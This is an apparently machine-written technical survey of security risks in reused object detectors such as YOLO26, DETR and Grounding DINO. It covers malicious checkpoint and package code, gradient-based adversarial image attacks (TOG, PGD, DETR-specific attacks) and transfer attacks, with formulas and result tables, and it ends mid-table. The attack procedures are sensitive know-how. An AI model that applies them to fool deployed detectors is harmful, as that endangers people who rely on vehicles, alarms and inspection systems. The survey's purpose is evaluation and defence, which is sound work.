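# Security of Pre-trained and Open-source Object Detectors

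## What a reused object detector consists of and where it can be attacked

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. Developers build detectors into cars, robots, factory inspection lines and surveillance systems. Most start from a checkpoint, which is a file of trained weights that someone else has published, rather than training a detector from scratch. They download the checkpoint and the code that runs it, then either deploy the model unchanged or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own images.

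Reusing a detector saves a lot of labelling and computing, but it creates security risks. An attacker can download and study the same checkpoint that a team deploys, and the team runs files and code it probably never inspected. Researchers have made detectors fail with altered images and printed patches, and slowed them down with specially made inputs. They have also planted backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern is present) and found ways to run malicious code from model files and packages. Following a single image through a detector makes it easier to see where each attack enters.

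### From pixels to a list of boxes

YOLO26 (YOLO stands for "you only look once") is a detector family that Ultralytics released in January 2026. To detect objects in a street photograph, the software first resizes it, typically to 640 by 640 pixels, and scales the colour values to between 0 and 1. The backbone, the first part of the network, then turns the pixels into features, which are grids of numbers that respond to edges, textures and larger shapes. The detection head turns those features into candidate boxes. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dense head with 8,400 candidates per image, each with four box coordinates and a score for every class.

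Nearly all of these candidates are useless because they cover background, such as sky or tarmac, or duplicate another box around the same object. The detector first drops every candidate whose score is below a confidence threshold. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then takes the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes the other boxes of that class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next-highest remaining box. The boxes that remain form the final list.

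The threshold and NMS are ordinary code with a few settings, and an attacker can target both. With a threshold of 0.4, an object whose score drops from 0.45 to 0.35 disappears from the output, even if the image barely changed. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) catalogues attacks that mostly work by raising or lowering the confidence score. The running time of NMS grows with the number of candidates that pass the threshold, so an attacker can slow it down by faking a dense scene. *YOLO26* (2026), a separate analysis of the same detector family, describes NMS as a sequential step whose delay varies in dense scenes.

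### The main families

Faster R-CNN is the usual example of a two-stage detector. Its region proposal network picks out areas that may hold an object, and a second stage classifies each area and refines its box. One-stage detectors such as SSD, RetinaNet and most YOLO versions skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes across the whole image in one pass, which makes them faster. Both types normally end with NMS.

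DETR, which researchers at Facebook published in 2020, does not need non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate detections. It uses a transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and a fixed set of "object queries" that each yield at most one detection. During training, an algorithm matches every real object to exactly one prediction, so the model learns not to produce duplicates. RT-DETR and D-FINE are faster descendants.

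However, a detector's family name no longer shows whether it uses NMS. YOLOv10 added a second head that learns to make one prediction per object. YOLO26 uses such a head by default and outputs at most 300 boxes per image without NMS. Jocher and colleagues kept the dense head, which needs NMS, as an option because it is typically slightly more accurate.

Open-vocabulary detectors take a text prompt along with the image and return boxes for whatever the text names. Grounding DINO, GLIP and YOLO-World are the best known. The example code on Hugging Face's *Grounding DINO model (base variant)* page uses the prompt "a cat. a remote control." with user-set thresholds of 0.4 for the box and 0.3 for the text match. Grounding DINO follows the DETR design and has no NMS step. YOLOE-26, Ultralytics' own open-vocabulary model, starts from released YOLO26 weights and adds a text encoder. For security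 purposes, an open-vocabulary detector has one more input than other detectors, the text prompt, and one more set of weights from an outside source, those of the text encoder.

### What comes with the download

Ultralytics' *Get Started* page reduces using a detector to two commands. The first installs a Python package, and the second runs a pre-trained YOLO26 model on an image, downloading the weights automatically. A team that runs both has accepted the package's code and the model's weights.

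A reused detector includes a checkpoint. The file list on Hugging Face's *grounding-dino-base* page shows 933 MB of weights in safetensors, a format designed to hold numbers and no executable code. The same folder holds a second copy of the weights as a pickle file, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. The small configuration files that describe the architecture and preprocessing can also be dangerous. When the security company Trail of Bits reviewed YOLOv7 in 2023, it found that an attacker could hide code in the text file that describes the model's layers, and that YOLOv7 would execute it on loading. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* notes that users commonly fetch such files from third-party sites.

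Some of the weights in a detector checkpoint come from earlier models. detrex's *Model Zoo*, a catalogue of DETR-type detectors, lists a DETR whose ResNet-50 backbone was first trained as an image classifier on ImageNet. The entry is marked "converted", meaning that detrex repackaged weights from another release. NVIDIA's *Pretrained Grounding DINO with Commercial License* page describes a version of Grounding DINO with a backbone trained on a proprietary NVIDIA dataset and a text encoder that started from the public language model BERT. Its training also used about 1.8 million further images from public collections. A company that fine-tunes this checkpoint on a few thousand of its own images depends on all of that data, including the proprietary dataset, which it cannot inspect.

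The Python package and its dependencies run with the user's permissions, so the December 2024 compromise of the ultralytics package put users at risk even if their weights were clean.

The last component is the export format. Teams usually convert the original file for the phone or camera it will run on, and Ultralytics supports 19 export targets. Conversion can change the model's behaviour. Some runtimes lack an operation that YOLO26's default head needs, so the export falls back to the dense head with NMS. A team that chose YOLO26 because it had no NMS step to overload could therefore still have one on its device. A more worrying difference is that Trail of Bits found an input for which the original YOLOv7 model and its exported version gave different outputs. An attacker could publish a model that misbehaves only after export, where few people test.

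Converted files also circulate on their own. Hugging Face's *YOLO26 ONNX* page offers ready-made conversions to save others the step, but anyone who downloads one is trusting the uploader as well as Ultralytics. LibreYOLO's developers took more care when they repackaged DETR's weights on Hugging Face. They publish the source file's cryptographic fingerprint and report that their version gives exactly the same outputs as the original on identical inputs, and users can check both.

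Nobody counts how many deployments inherit these parts, and the available figures are rough. According to pepy.tech's *ultralytics* page, the package had passed 230 million downloads by late November 2026, 5.1 million of them in the preceding 30 days. Those counts include repeated installs by automated build systems, so the number of users must be far smaller. The breakdown by version is perhaps more informative, because it shows that some installations stay on old code for a long time. Version 8.3.62 still accounted for 2.8% of the last quarter's downloads, when the newest release was 8.4.216.

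Other detectors are also popular. Star History's *ultralytics/yolov5* page showed 17,500 forks (personal copies of the code) for the 2020 detector YOLOv5 in August 2026. A mirror of Grounding DINO's Hugging Face page, *grounding dino base*, showed 1.93 million monthly downloads in May 2026. This is plausible, since Hugging Face's own count, displayed on the user profile *Gregory Brunner*, was 1.12 million in April 2025. Microsoft's Table Transformer, a DETR-type model that finds rows and columns in scanned tables, stood at 1.37 million downloads on Hugging Face in June 2026. The original DETR with a ResNet-101 backbone had only 58,278 monthly downloads on Hugging Face's *detr resnet 101* page, so the popularity of an original checkpoint is a poor measure of how widely its design has spread.

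### Who can reach which part

| Part | Who can reach it | What they can cause |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Anyone in front of the camera | Missed, invented or mislabelled objects |
| The image file or video stream | Someone who can alter or submit images | The same, plus shifted boxes and delay |
| Training images and labels | Someone who contributes to or publishes a dataset | A backdoor, or lower accuracy |
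| Checkpoint and backbone weights | Someone who uploads or replaces the file | A backdoor; code execution if the format allows it |
| Configuration file | Someone who hosts or edits it | Code execution, crashes |
| Python package and dependencies | Someone who compromises the release process | Code execution |
| Exported model | Someone who converts and shares it | Behaviour that the original lacks |

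An attacker in front of the camera has the least access and does not need to break into anything, but faces the hardest technical job because a printed pattern has to work in changing light and from changing angles. Altering the pixels directly is technically easier but requires access to the image between the camera and the detector. If the detector belongs to a service that accepts uploads, every customer has that access.

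An attacker who poisons data or tampers with a checkpoint acts months before the victim has chosen a detector, and may never learn who the victim is. Someone who compromises a package may have no interest in object detection and instead want the computer that runs the package, along with its credentials and data.

Researchers use fairly consistent terms for attack outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish attacks that make objects vanish, attacks that fabricate objects and attacks that change labels, and they treat added delay separately, as an attack on availability. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, add attacks that only shift the boxes. Many published methods are designed to make the output as wrong as possible, without targeting a particular outcome. Both taxonomies omit code execution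 because they cover only altered inputs. It should be included because an attacker who achieves it can replace the detector's output with anything.

The worst outcome depends on the application. For a burglar alarm, it is failing to detect a person. For a braking system, detecting a person who isn't there is also dangerous.

### What public weights give away

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the target's own weights to compute the altered image. With the weights, the attacker can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the output, and so which changes do the most harm. A black-box attacker does not have the weights and must query the target or develop the attack on a surrogate, another detector whose weights the attacker has.

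The distinction between white-box and black-box access offers no protection for a public checkpoint deployed unchanged, because everyone has the weights. Putting the model behind a web service hardly helps. Cloudflare's *detr-resnet-50* page advertises a hosted copy of Meta's DETR. Customers send images and get boxes back, but anyone can download the public DETR checkpoint and prepare an attack offline, without sending Cloudflare any suspicious queries.

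Fine-tuning helps somewhat because the final weights are now private, which makes the attack technically black-box. But the attacker still knows the architecture and the exact starting weights. If the team froze the backbone during fine-tuning, as teams often do to save computation, the backbone is identical to the one in the public file. Winter and colleagues call this partial knowledge grey-box.

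An attacker may be able to find the checkpoint a detector was fine-tuned from with no effort. Mixpeek's *detr-resnet-50_finetuned_fss1000* page reproduces the public tags of a small fine-tuned detector, which list its base checkpoint as DETR with ResNet-101. The model's name contains ResNet-50, so one of the two is presumably wrong, but an attacker could try both.

It is less clear how much partial knowledge helps an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues computed altered images on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and tested them on other detectors with the same type of backbone. RetinaNet lost 19% of its accuracy score and FCOS, another one-stage detector, lost under 7%, so a shared backbone design does not guarantee that an attack will transfer well. However, these detectors were trained separately, and a fine-tuned copy is much more similar to its public parent than RetinaNet is to Faster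 R-CNN. I would therefore not treat the FCOS figure as evidence that fine-tuned copies are safe.

### How researchers measure the damage

Scoring a detector starts with deciding whether a predicted box is close enough to the real one. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. A box of the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5, a common pass mark. If an attack pushes it slightly further, the evaluation counts two errors, a false detection and a missed object.

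Average precision summarizes, for one class, how many detections are correct and how many real objects the detector finds as the confidence threshold varies. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over classes. The usual version for COCO, the standard test collection with 80 classes of everyday objects, also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Papers call both versions mAP, though their values differ a lot.

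Detectors start from different clean scores, so comparisons of attacks often use the relative mAP drop, the share of the clean score that the attack destroys. Nguyen and colleagues ran a white-box attack called TOG on Faster R-CNN over the 5,000 COCO validation images. They allowed ten rounds of adjustment and a perturbation budget of 10/255, meaning that no colour value could move by more than 10 of its 255 steps. The score fell from 58.1 to 25.8:

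$$1-\frac{25.8}{58.1}=0.556$$

That is a drop of 32.3 points, or 55.6%. The 58.1 is almost certainly a score at the lenient IoU threshold of 0.5, because detrex lists only 42.0 for DETR with the same type of backbone on the measure averaged over IoU thresholds, and Nguyen and colleagues describe DETR as the stronger detector on clean images.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the same attack lowers YOLOv3's score from 52.8 to 21.7. This is a drop of 58.9%, but they print 60.22%, so published relative drops are worth recalculating. The relative drop can also mislead someone choosing between detectors. A detector that falls from 60 to 40 loses a third of its score, and one that falls from 35 to 30 loses only a seventh. The first still scores higher after the attack.

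Some attacks barely change mAP. A patch that hides one person affects one box among thousands, a backdoor does not activate on clean test images, and a slowed detector may return correct boxes too late. For these attacks, researchers report delay or an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Papers define success differently, so Nguyen and colleagues left this rate out of their comparison.

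## Image perturbations computed from a detector's own weights

TOG, the attack that cut Faster R-CNN's mAP by more than half, needs only an image, the detector's public weights and a few seconds on a graphics card. The attacker uses the same calculation that developers use to train detectors, but changes the image's pixels instead of the detector's weights.

### The losses behind a detection

Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the predicted boxes get further from the correct ones. Most detectors add up three losses: one for objectness (whether a candidate box contains anything at all), one for the class and one for the position of the box. Winter and colleagues give typical forms:

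$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[o_i\log\hat{o}_i+(1-o_i)\log(1-\hat{o}_i)\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}=-\sum_{i\in\mathcal{O}}\log\hat{p}_i(c_i)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{box}}=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{O}}\ \sum_{j\in\{x,y,w,h\}}\mathrm{SmoothL1}\left(b_i^{(j)}-\hat{b}_i^{(j)}\right)$$

Symbols with a hat are the detector's predictions, and those without are the correct values. In the first formula, $o_i$ is 1 if candidate $i$ should contain an object and 0 if it should be background. The other two sums cover only the set $\mathcal{O}$ of candidates that belong to a real object. $\hat{p}_i(c_i)$ is the probability the detector assigns to the correct class $c_i$, and $b_i$ holds the centre, width and height of the box. Smooth L1 squares small errors and treats large ones linearly, so one badly placed box does not dominate the total.

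A candidate on a real car with an objectness score of 0.90 adds $-\ln 0.90$, or about 0.11, to the first loss. If the score drops to 0.16, the candidate adds 1.83. An attacker who raises this loss therefore pushes the detector towards treating the car as background. Some detectors have no separate objectness score, and Nguyen and colleagues note that attacks on them use the class confidence instead.

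### Gradient steps on the pixels

In training, the images stay fixed and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, reverse this: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the image. Their method is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard way to compute adversarial images. If the goal is simply to make the output wrong, each step is

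$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L}(x_t,y;\theta)\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $x_t$ the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct objects and $\theta$ the weights.

The attacker runs the image through the detector and computes the loss. One backward pass then gives the gradient, which measures, for each colour value of each pixel, how fast the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the same small step $\alpha$, upwards where the sign is positive and downwards where it is negative. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value that has moved more than the budget $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. The altered image has a different gradient, so the attacker recomputes it before repeating the step.

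Chow and colleagues let each colour value in the image change by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 colour steps. Their attack changed each value by 0.008 in each of ten rounds. A value can reach its limit in four rounds, and the other six let the attack reverse changes that no longer help. The one-step version of this attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

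Using only the sign of the gradient suits this kind of budget. Each value may move by $\epsilon$ regardless of the others, so under a linear approximation, moving every value by the full $\epsilon$ produces the largest change.

An illustrative calculation shows why such small changes are enough. Take an image of 640 by 640 pixels with three colour channels, which gives 1,228,800 values, and a detection whose logit (the raw score before the detector squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1) is 2.2. That corresponds to a confidence of 0.90. Assume that the gradient of the logit has a mean absolute size of 0.0001 per value. With a budget of 8/255, the logit changes by roughly

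$$\Delta z\approx-\epsilon\sum_k|g_k|=-\frac{8}{255}\times 1{,}228{,}800\times 0.0001\approx-3.9$$

The logit falls to about −1.7 and the confidence to 0.16, below a threshold of 0.4. On average, each colour value contributes only about three millionths to the fall in the logit. The attack works because more than a million of these contributions all have the same sign.

Random noise of the same strength does far less, because the contributions mostly cancel. If every gradient entry had a size of 0.0001 and the signs of the changes were random, the logit would typically move by about 0.003. On real detectors, Nguyen and colleagues found that random noise with a budget of 10/255 reduced mAP by 5.9% for Faster R-CNN and 2.8% for YOLOv3, while TOG with the same budget reduced it by well over half for both.

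The straight-line estimate becomes less accurate as the image changes, so the attacker takes several small steps. A detector also produces many candidate boxes for one object. If the attack suppresses only the best one, non-maximum suppression no longer deletes the next-best one, which then appears in the output. The loss therefore has to cover all the candidates at once.

### Four attacks from one procedure

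Older gradient attacks depended on the region proposals of two-stage detectors. DAG, for example, loosens non-maximum suppression in the proposal stage so that it removes only proposals that overlap by more than 90%. It then assigns each remaining proposal a random wrong label and changes the image until the detector predicts those labels. YOLO and SSD don't use region proposals, so DAG cannot attack them directly.

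TOG needs only the losses, and any detector that someone has trained has those. By changing which loss to use, which answer to compare with and whether to push the loss up or down, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, obtain four attacks:

| Variant | Loss | Compared with | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | All three | The correct objects | Up |
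| Vanishing | Objectness | An empty image | Down |
| Fabrication | Objectness | An empty image | Up |
| Mislabelling | All three | The same boxes with the attacker's labels | Down |

Vanishing and fabrication attacks optimize the same objective in opposite directions. A vanishing attack alters the image so that the detector finds no objects, while a fabrication attack pushes the output as far from that empty result as the perturbation budget allows, filling it with false boxes. Mislabelling attacks can target selected objects. In one example, the attack causes the detector to label stop signs as umbrellas while still detecting the person and the car correctly.

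The names in the table are not used consistently across papers. The earlier paper by Chow and colleagues defines fabrication as increasing the whole loss, measured against the detector's own output on the clean image. This is almost exactly what the later paper calls untargeted. Anyone comparing "TOG-fabrication" scores from two papers should check which formula each one used.

In that earlier paper, the attacks removed nearly all of the detectors' accuracy. YOLOv3's mAP on COCO fell from 54.89 on clean images to 0.51 under the vanishing attack, 5.89 under the fabrication attack, and 0.90 under an attack that relabelled every object as the class the detector considered least likely. SSD with 512-pixel input did slightly better against the vanishing attack on PASCAL VOC, an older 20-class dataset, where its mAP fell from 79.83 to 9.90.

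These attacks compute a new perturbation for every image, which makes them hard to use on live video. Chow and colleagues therefore also trained a universal perturbation, meant to hide objects in any image. Training it took eight hours for a YOLOv3 with a small MobileNet backbone, but adding it to a new image took 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for computing a fresh vanishing attack. It was weaker than the per-image attack. It lowered the standard YOLOv3's score on PASCAL VOC from 83.43 to 14.16, but the 512-pixel SSD's only from 79.83 to 46.17. These are white-box results, because each perturbation was trained on the weights of the detector it was meant to fool. Chow and colleagues call the attack black-box because it needs no access to the detector at the moment of use.

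### TOG on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3

Nguyen and colleagues tested TOG independently. They rewrote it for PyTorch and ran it with a perturbation budget of 10/255 against public checkpoints from MMDetection, a popular open-source detection library. The table gives the mAP under attack and, in brackets, the relative drop calculated from the clean mAP, which was 58.1 for Faster R-CNN and 52.8 for YOLOv3.

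| Variant | Steps | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1 | 48.3 (16.9%) | 45.0 (14.8%) |
| Untargeted | 10 | 25.8 (55.6%) | 21.7 (58.9%) |
| Vanishing | 1 | 44.8 (22.9%) | 39.9 (24.4%) |
| Vanishing | 10 | 40.2 (30.8%) | 32.1 (39.2%) |
| Fabrication | 1 | 51.4 (11.5%) | 45.6 (13.6%) |
| Fabrication | 10 | 45.0 (22.5%) | 38.3 (27.5%) |

Besides the 60.2% figure for YOLOv3, Nguyen and colleagues report one other drop that does not match the detector's score under attack. They give 14.8% for Faster R-CNN after ten steps of fabrication, but the score implies a drop of 22.5%.

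The untargeted attack does more than three times as much damage with ten steps as with one, while the vanishing attack gains much less from the extra steps. Ten untargeted steps took 3.9 seconds per image on Faster R-CNN and 0.85 seconds on YOLOv3, using an old GTX 1080 graphics card. That is fast enough for an attacker who submits photographs to a web service but too slow, at least on that card, for someone tampering with a live camera feed at ten or more frames per second, who would need something like the universal perturbation.

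Fabrication is probably a bigger problem for many users than the fabrication rows show. Average precision ranks detections by confidence, so invented boxes lower the score only a little if they rank below the real ones. A vehicle that brakes for any box above a confidence threshold would still brake for invented boxes above it.

### White-box attacks on DETR

DETR has neither region proposals nor non-maximum suppression, and some researchers hoped its attention layers, which let each part of the image draw on every other part, would make it harder to fool. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) tested four DETR checkpoints on the 5,000 COCO validation images. The checkpoints are the standard and "DC5" versions of DETR with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones. The DC5 versions keep a finer grid of features. Scores are the stricter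 mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds.

| Checkpoint | Clean | FGSM, 1 step | PGD, 10 steps | DETR-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 32.7 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, DC5 | 43.3 | 34.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 33.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-101, DC5 | 44.9 | 35.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |

A single step with a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255) removes 21% to 23% of these models' mAP, and ten steps of PGD remove 83% to 86%. This version of PGD is fairly crude, since it uses only the class labels and ignores the box losses. It can still lower mAP this much because a well-placed box with the wrong label counts as an error.

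Nazeri and colleagues use epsilon for the step size in PGD, and they report results for values of 0.03 and 0.1. Both runs have the same limit of 10/255, so 0.1 does not mean a budget of 25 colour steps. The PGD column in the table shows the larger step, which is so big that each round moves nearly every value to one end of its allowed range. The smaller step leaves the standard ResNet-50 model at 9.5, so the choice matters little here.

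Nazeri and colleagues designed the attack in the last column for DETR, which refines its predictions over several decoder layers. During training, each layer has its own loss. The attack raises the box losses of every layer, including the final one, and attacks the class scores at the same time. It runs for 200 rounds and sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Instead, it minimizes that size as part of its objective, following the older C&W method. In the sample images, its changes are less visible than PGD's, but the last two columns can't be compared fairly because the attacks don't share a perturbation limit.

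The same study retrained the four models on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. The retrained models scored between 35.2 and 38.3 on clean images and between 2.3 and 3.4 under PGD. Retraining a public model on images from one's own application therefore gave no protection against an attacker who had the retrained weights. If those weights stay private, the protection depends on how well perturbations computed on other detectors transfer to the retrained model.

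Nazeri and colleagues also looked at the attention maps in DETR's encoder, which relates regions of the image to one another. On a clean photograph, the map covers the whole outline of the object. After a PGD or C&W attack, the highlighted area shrinks. The encoder's attention similarly collapses under AFOG, an attack built for DETR-type detectors, although AFOG only optimizes a detection loss. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), AFOG learns a weighting map along with the perturbation and uses it to concentrate the changes on the most vulnerable regions of the image.

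*Corrupting Attention* makes that side effect the goal and attacks the attention directly. The method works on DETR and on DINO, a later detector of the same type in which each point attends to a few sampled locations instead of the whole image. The weakness is therefore unlikely to come from one particular form of attention. Attackers also have an additional target in DETR-type detectors.

### A comparison across many detectors

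Studies of two or four checkpoints cannot show whether some detector designs resist attacks better than others. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) makes the broadest comparison. Its detection half, DetecBench, attacks 61 detectors from the MMDetection library with PGD and the closely related basic iterative method, using up to 20 steps. Each detector's "reliability" is its lowest mAP under these attacks.

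Clean accuracy was a poor guide to reliability. The text reports a weak positive correlation in one place and no correlation in another, but either way, a buyer could not use the standard leaderboard to find a detector that resists attack. Detectors with transformer backbones did marginally better than those with convolutional ones, and larger models did moderately better than smaller ones. GLIP, RTMDet and two DETR descendants, DINO and DDQ-DETR, resisted attack notably well, but only with large backbones.

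DetecBench lists MM Grounding DINO, an open reimplementation of Grounding DINO, among the detectors with good reliability under attack, but later states that the researchers lacked the computing power to attack it. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the benchmark provides no usable evidence about that model.

The choice of attacks also limits the conclusions. The researchers used general-purpose attacks so that one method would fit every architecture, and argued that they care about relative performance, not absolute scores. This argument is only partly convincing. A ranking is fair if the attack works about equally well on every design, but a generic attack may fail on one detector for reasons that an attacker could quickly fix. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark may miss weaknesses specific to detection. It also predates YOLO26, whose scores under attack cannot be inferred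 from those of older YOLO models.

### Why the numbers move so much

The two sets of TOG results differ widely. Chow and colleagues report that ten steps of the vanishing attack, with a budget of about 8/255, reduce YOLOv3's mAP on COCO by 99%. Nguyen and colleagues ran ten steps of an attack with the same name, with a larger budget, on a YOLOv3 with the same Darknet-53 backbone and measured a drop of 39%.

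Their YOLOv3 came from a different code base with different weights, and they rebuilt the attack from its published description, so they warn that their results may differ from the originals. The step size, the exact form of the loss and the image preprocessing could all contribute, and it is hard to say which matters most. YOLOv3's 39% drop under TOG is therefore a result for one implementation of the attack on one checkpoint, and a better attack on that checkpoint might do much more damage.

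The gap is even wider for DETR. Nguyen and colleagues also attacked DETR with ResNet-50 by giving its own weights to EBAD, a method designed to combine several surrogate detectors. DETR lost 8.0% of its mAP on 500 images, the lowest white-box drop of the seven detectors in that test, and they describe it as relatively robust. Under the PGD attack of Nazeri and colleagues, with the same perturbation limit of 10/255, DETR with ResNet-50 lost 83%. The two groups score boxes somewhat differently, but that cannot plausibly explain a tenfold difference.

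The EBAD results themselves suggested that the attack was weak. Random noise alone reduced DETR's performance by 5.5%, so the attack had achieved little beyond what noise does. Images computed on RetinaNet, a different detector, reduced DETR's performance slightly more (8.8%) than images computed on DETR itself. An attacker with the target's own weights should do at least as well as one without them, so EBAD most likely made poor use of those weights. On Faster R-CNN, ten rounds of EBAD also did less damage than one round (22.4% against 24.3%). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happened because the later rounds shrink the perturbation and are not aimed at lowering mAP.

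Small changes to the image before detection can also weaken an attack. The attacker computes a perturbation for a particular grid of pixels. Resizing the picture blends neighbouring pixels, so a value raised by eight steps may average out with one lowered by eight. The second paper by Chow and colleagues therefore treats success at a different input resolution as a form of transfer that researchers should measure separately. A test that saves, reloads and resizes the attacked images before detection may make the detector look much more robust than a test that feeds in the perturbed values directly.

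Resizing is an unreliable defence because an attacker who knows about it can include the resizing step in the gradient calculation, or average the gradient over many random transformations so that the perturbation still works after most of them. Researchers routinely use this averaging for printed patches, which have to work from many distances and angles.

### What a weak attack can and cannot establish

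Every attack result is a bound on one side only. If $\delta_{\text{found}}$ is the perturbation that a particular attack came up with, then

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{mAP}(x+\delta)\ \le\ \mathrm{mAP}(x+\delta_{\text{found}})$$

The left side is the score under the worst perturbation within the budget, which is what a defender wants to know. The right side is the score the experiment measures. PGD reduces DETR's score to 7.0, so the worst-case score is 7.0 or lower, and no later experiment on the same images and weights can raise that upper bound. Under EBAD, DETR keeps 92% of its original score, but the worst case could be anywhere from there down to zero.

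If many attackers will run a published tool with its default settings, it is useful to know that the tool performs badly against a given detector. That result is little evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who adapts the loss to it. For ordinary public checkpoints, which nobody has trained to resist attacks, it is safer to assume the near-zero scores that Chow and colleagues and Nazeri and colleagues obtained. A detector that appears to do much better needs to be tested with a stronger attack before anyone relies on the result.

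## Attacks carried over from one public detector to another

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can run the same gradient calculation on a surrogate model and hope the resulting image also fools the target. Public checkpoints are free surrogates, so a team that keeps its own weights private is relying on attacks to transfer poorly. How well they transfer depends heavily on the attack. Images computed on Faster R-CNN removed 7% of FCOS's mAP in one study and 97% in another.

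### Why an image may fool a second detector

In the earlier worked example, a white-box attack lowered a detection's logit by 3.9, from a starting value of 2.2 (a confidence of 0.90). An attacker with only a surrogate knows the signs of the surrogate's gradient, and some of them will be wrong for the target. If a share $p$ of the signs match and all gradient entries have the same size, the matching values lower the target's logit and the others raise it:

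$$\Delta z_{\text{target}}\approx-(2p-1)\times 3.9$$

With half the signs matching, the attack does no better than random noise. With 60% matching, the confidence falls only from 0.90 to 0.81. It falls below a threshold of 0.4 only when more than 80% match.

The damage from a white-box attack depends on how large the detector's gradients are. Transfer between detectors also depends on whether their gradients point the same way, so a detector can be very easy to attack using its own weights but hard to attack using another detector's.

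An attack may transfer poorly even between two detectors of the same design. Winter and colleagues computed TOG images on the YOLOv3 that comes with TOG's code and tested them on MMDetection's YOLOv3, which has different weights. The untargeted attack cut the first model's mAP from 78.7 to 1.9, but the second model's only from 75.8 to 59.5. The vanishing attack removed 78% of the first model's mAP and 12% of the second's.

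Preprocessing can also weaken a transferred attack. The same study ran AFOG, the attack built for DETR-type detectors, on DETR with a generous limit of 30 colour steps. DETR scored 80.3 on clean images and 13.2 on attacked images at the size the attack had used. When the researchers resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, the score rose to 66.6. Resizing alone undid most of the attack, even though the attacker had DETR's own weights.

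### Ensembles, context and features

An obvious remedy is to attack several surrogates at once, since a perturbation that fools detectors of different designs is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. The attacker minimizes a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ens}}(x+\delta)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta;\theta_m),\qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m=1$$

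Here $\theta_m$ are the weights of surrogate $m$, and $\alpha_m$ sets how much that surrogate counts. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the surrogate's output is what the attacker wants.

EBAD, a mislabelling attack, tunes this mixture with feedback. It computes a perturbation on the surrogates, submits the image to a "victim" detector, reads the victim's loss, adjusts the attack and repeats until the victim fails. Nguyen and colleagues class EBAD as black-box because it does not use the victim's weights. Winter and colleagues call it grey-box because it needs the loss value. Grey-box is the more useful label for a defender. A web service that returns a short list of boxes does not reveal its loss, although an attacker could probably estimate one from the scores. The attacker can also try the finished image on detectors that EBAD never queried, as the experiments below do.

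CAA exploits detectors' use of context. It uses statistics about which objects usually appear together, and when it changes one object's label, it also changes the labels of nearby "helper" objects so that the false scene makes sense. For example, to get a chair labelled as a sheep, it might also try to get a second chair labelled as a cow. CAA combines several surrogates and builds the image without contacting the victim.

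OSFD attacks the features inside a single surrogate without using the labels. It suppresses the features that matter most for the objects, amplifies nearby ones, and varies the image during the calculation so that the perturbation does not fit one exact input. This could plausibly improve transfer because backbones trained on similar photographs probably respond to similar edges, textures and shapes. Detection heads differ a lot between families, but they all depend on the backbone.

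| Attack | Weights needed | Contact with a victim while building the image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | One surrogate | None | Under 4 s |
| EBAD | Usually two or more surrogates | Repeated queries that return a loss | 17 s |
| CAA | Two or more surrogates | None | 84 s |
| OSFD | One surrogate | None | 44 s |

Winter and colleagues measured the last three times on a Titan RTX graphics card. Like TOG, all three methods are too slow for live video.

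### Seven detectors attacked with one another's weights

Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD on every pairing of seven public detectors, using 500 COCO images and a budget of 10/255. Each row of the table shows one target's relative mAP drop, in percent, on images made with each surrogate. Bold figures are white-box results. The last column shows the effect of random noise of the same strength on the target, measured in a separate run on 5,000 images.

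| Target | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-MobileNet | RetinaNet | FCOS | DETR | GLIP | Mean, other six | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | **17.4** | 10.2 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 6.0 | **22.8** | 6.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
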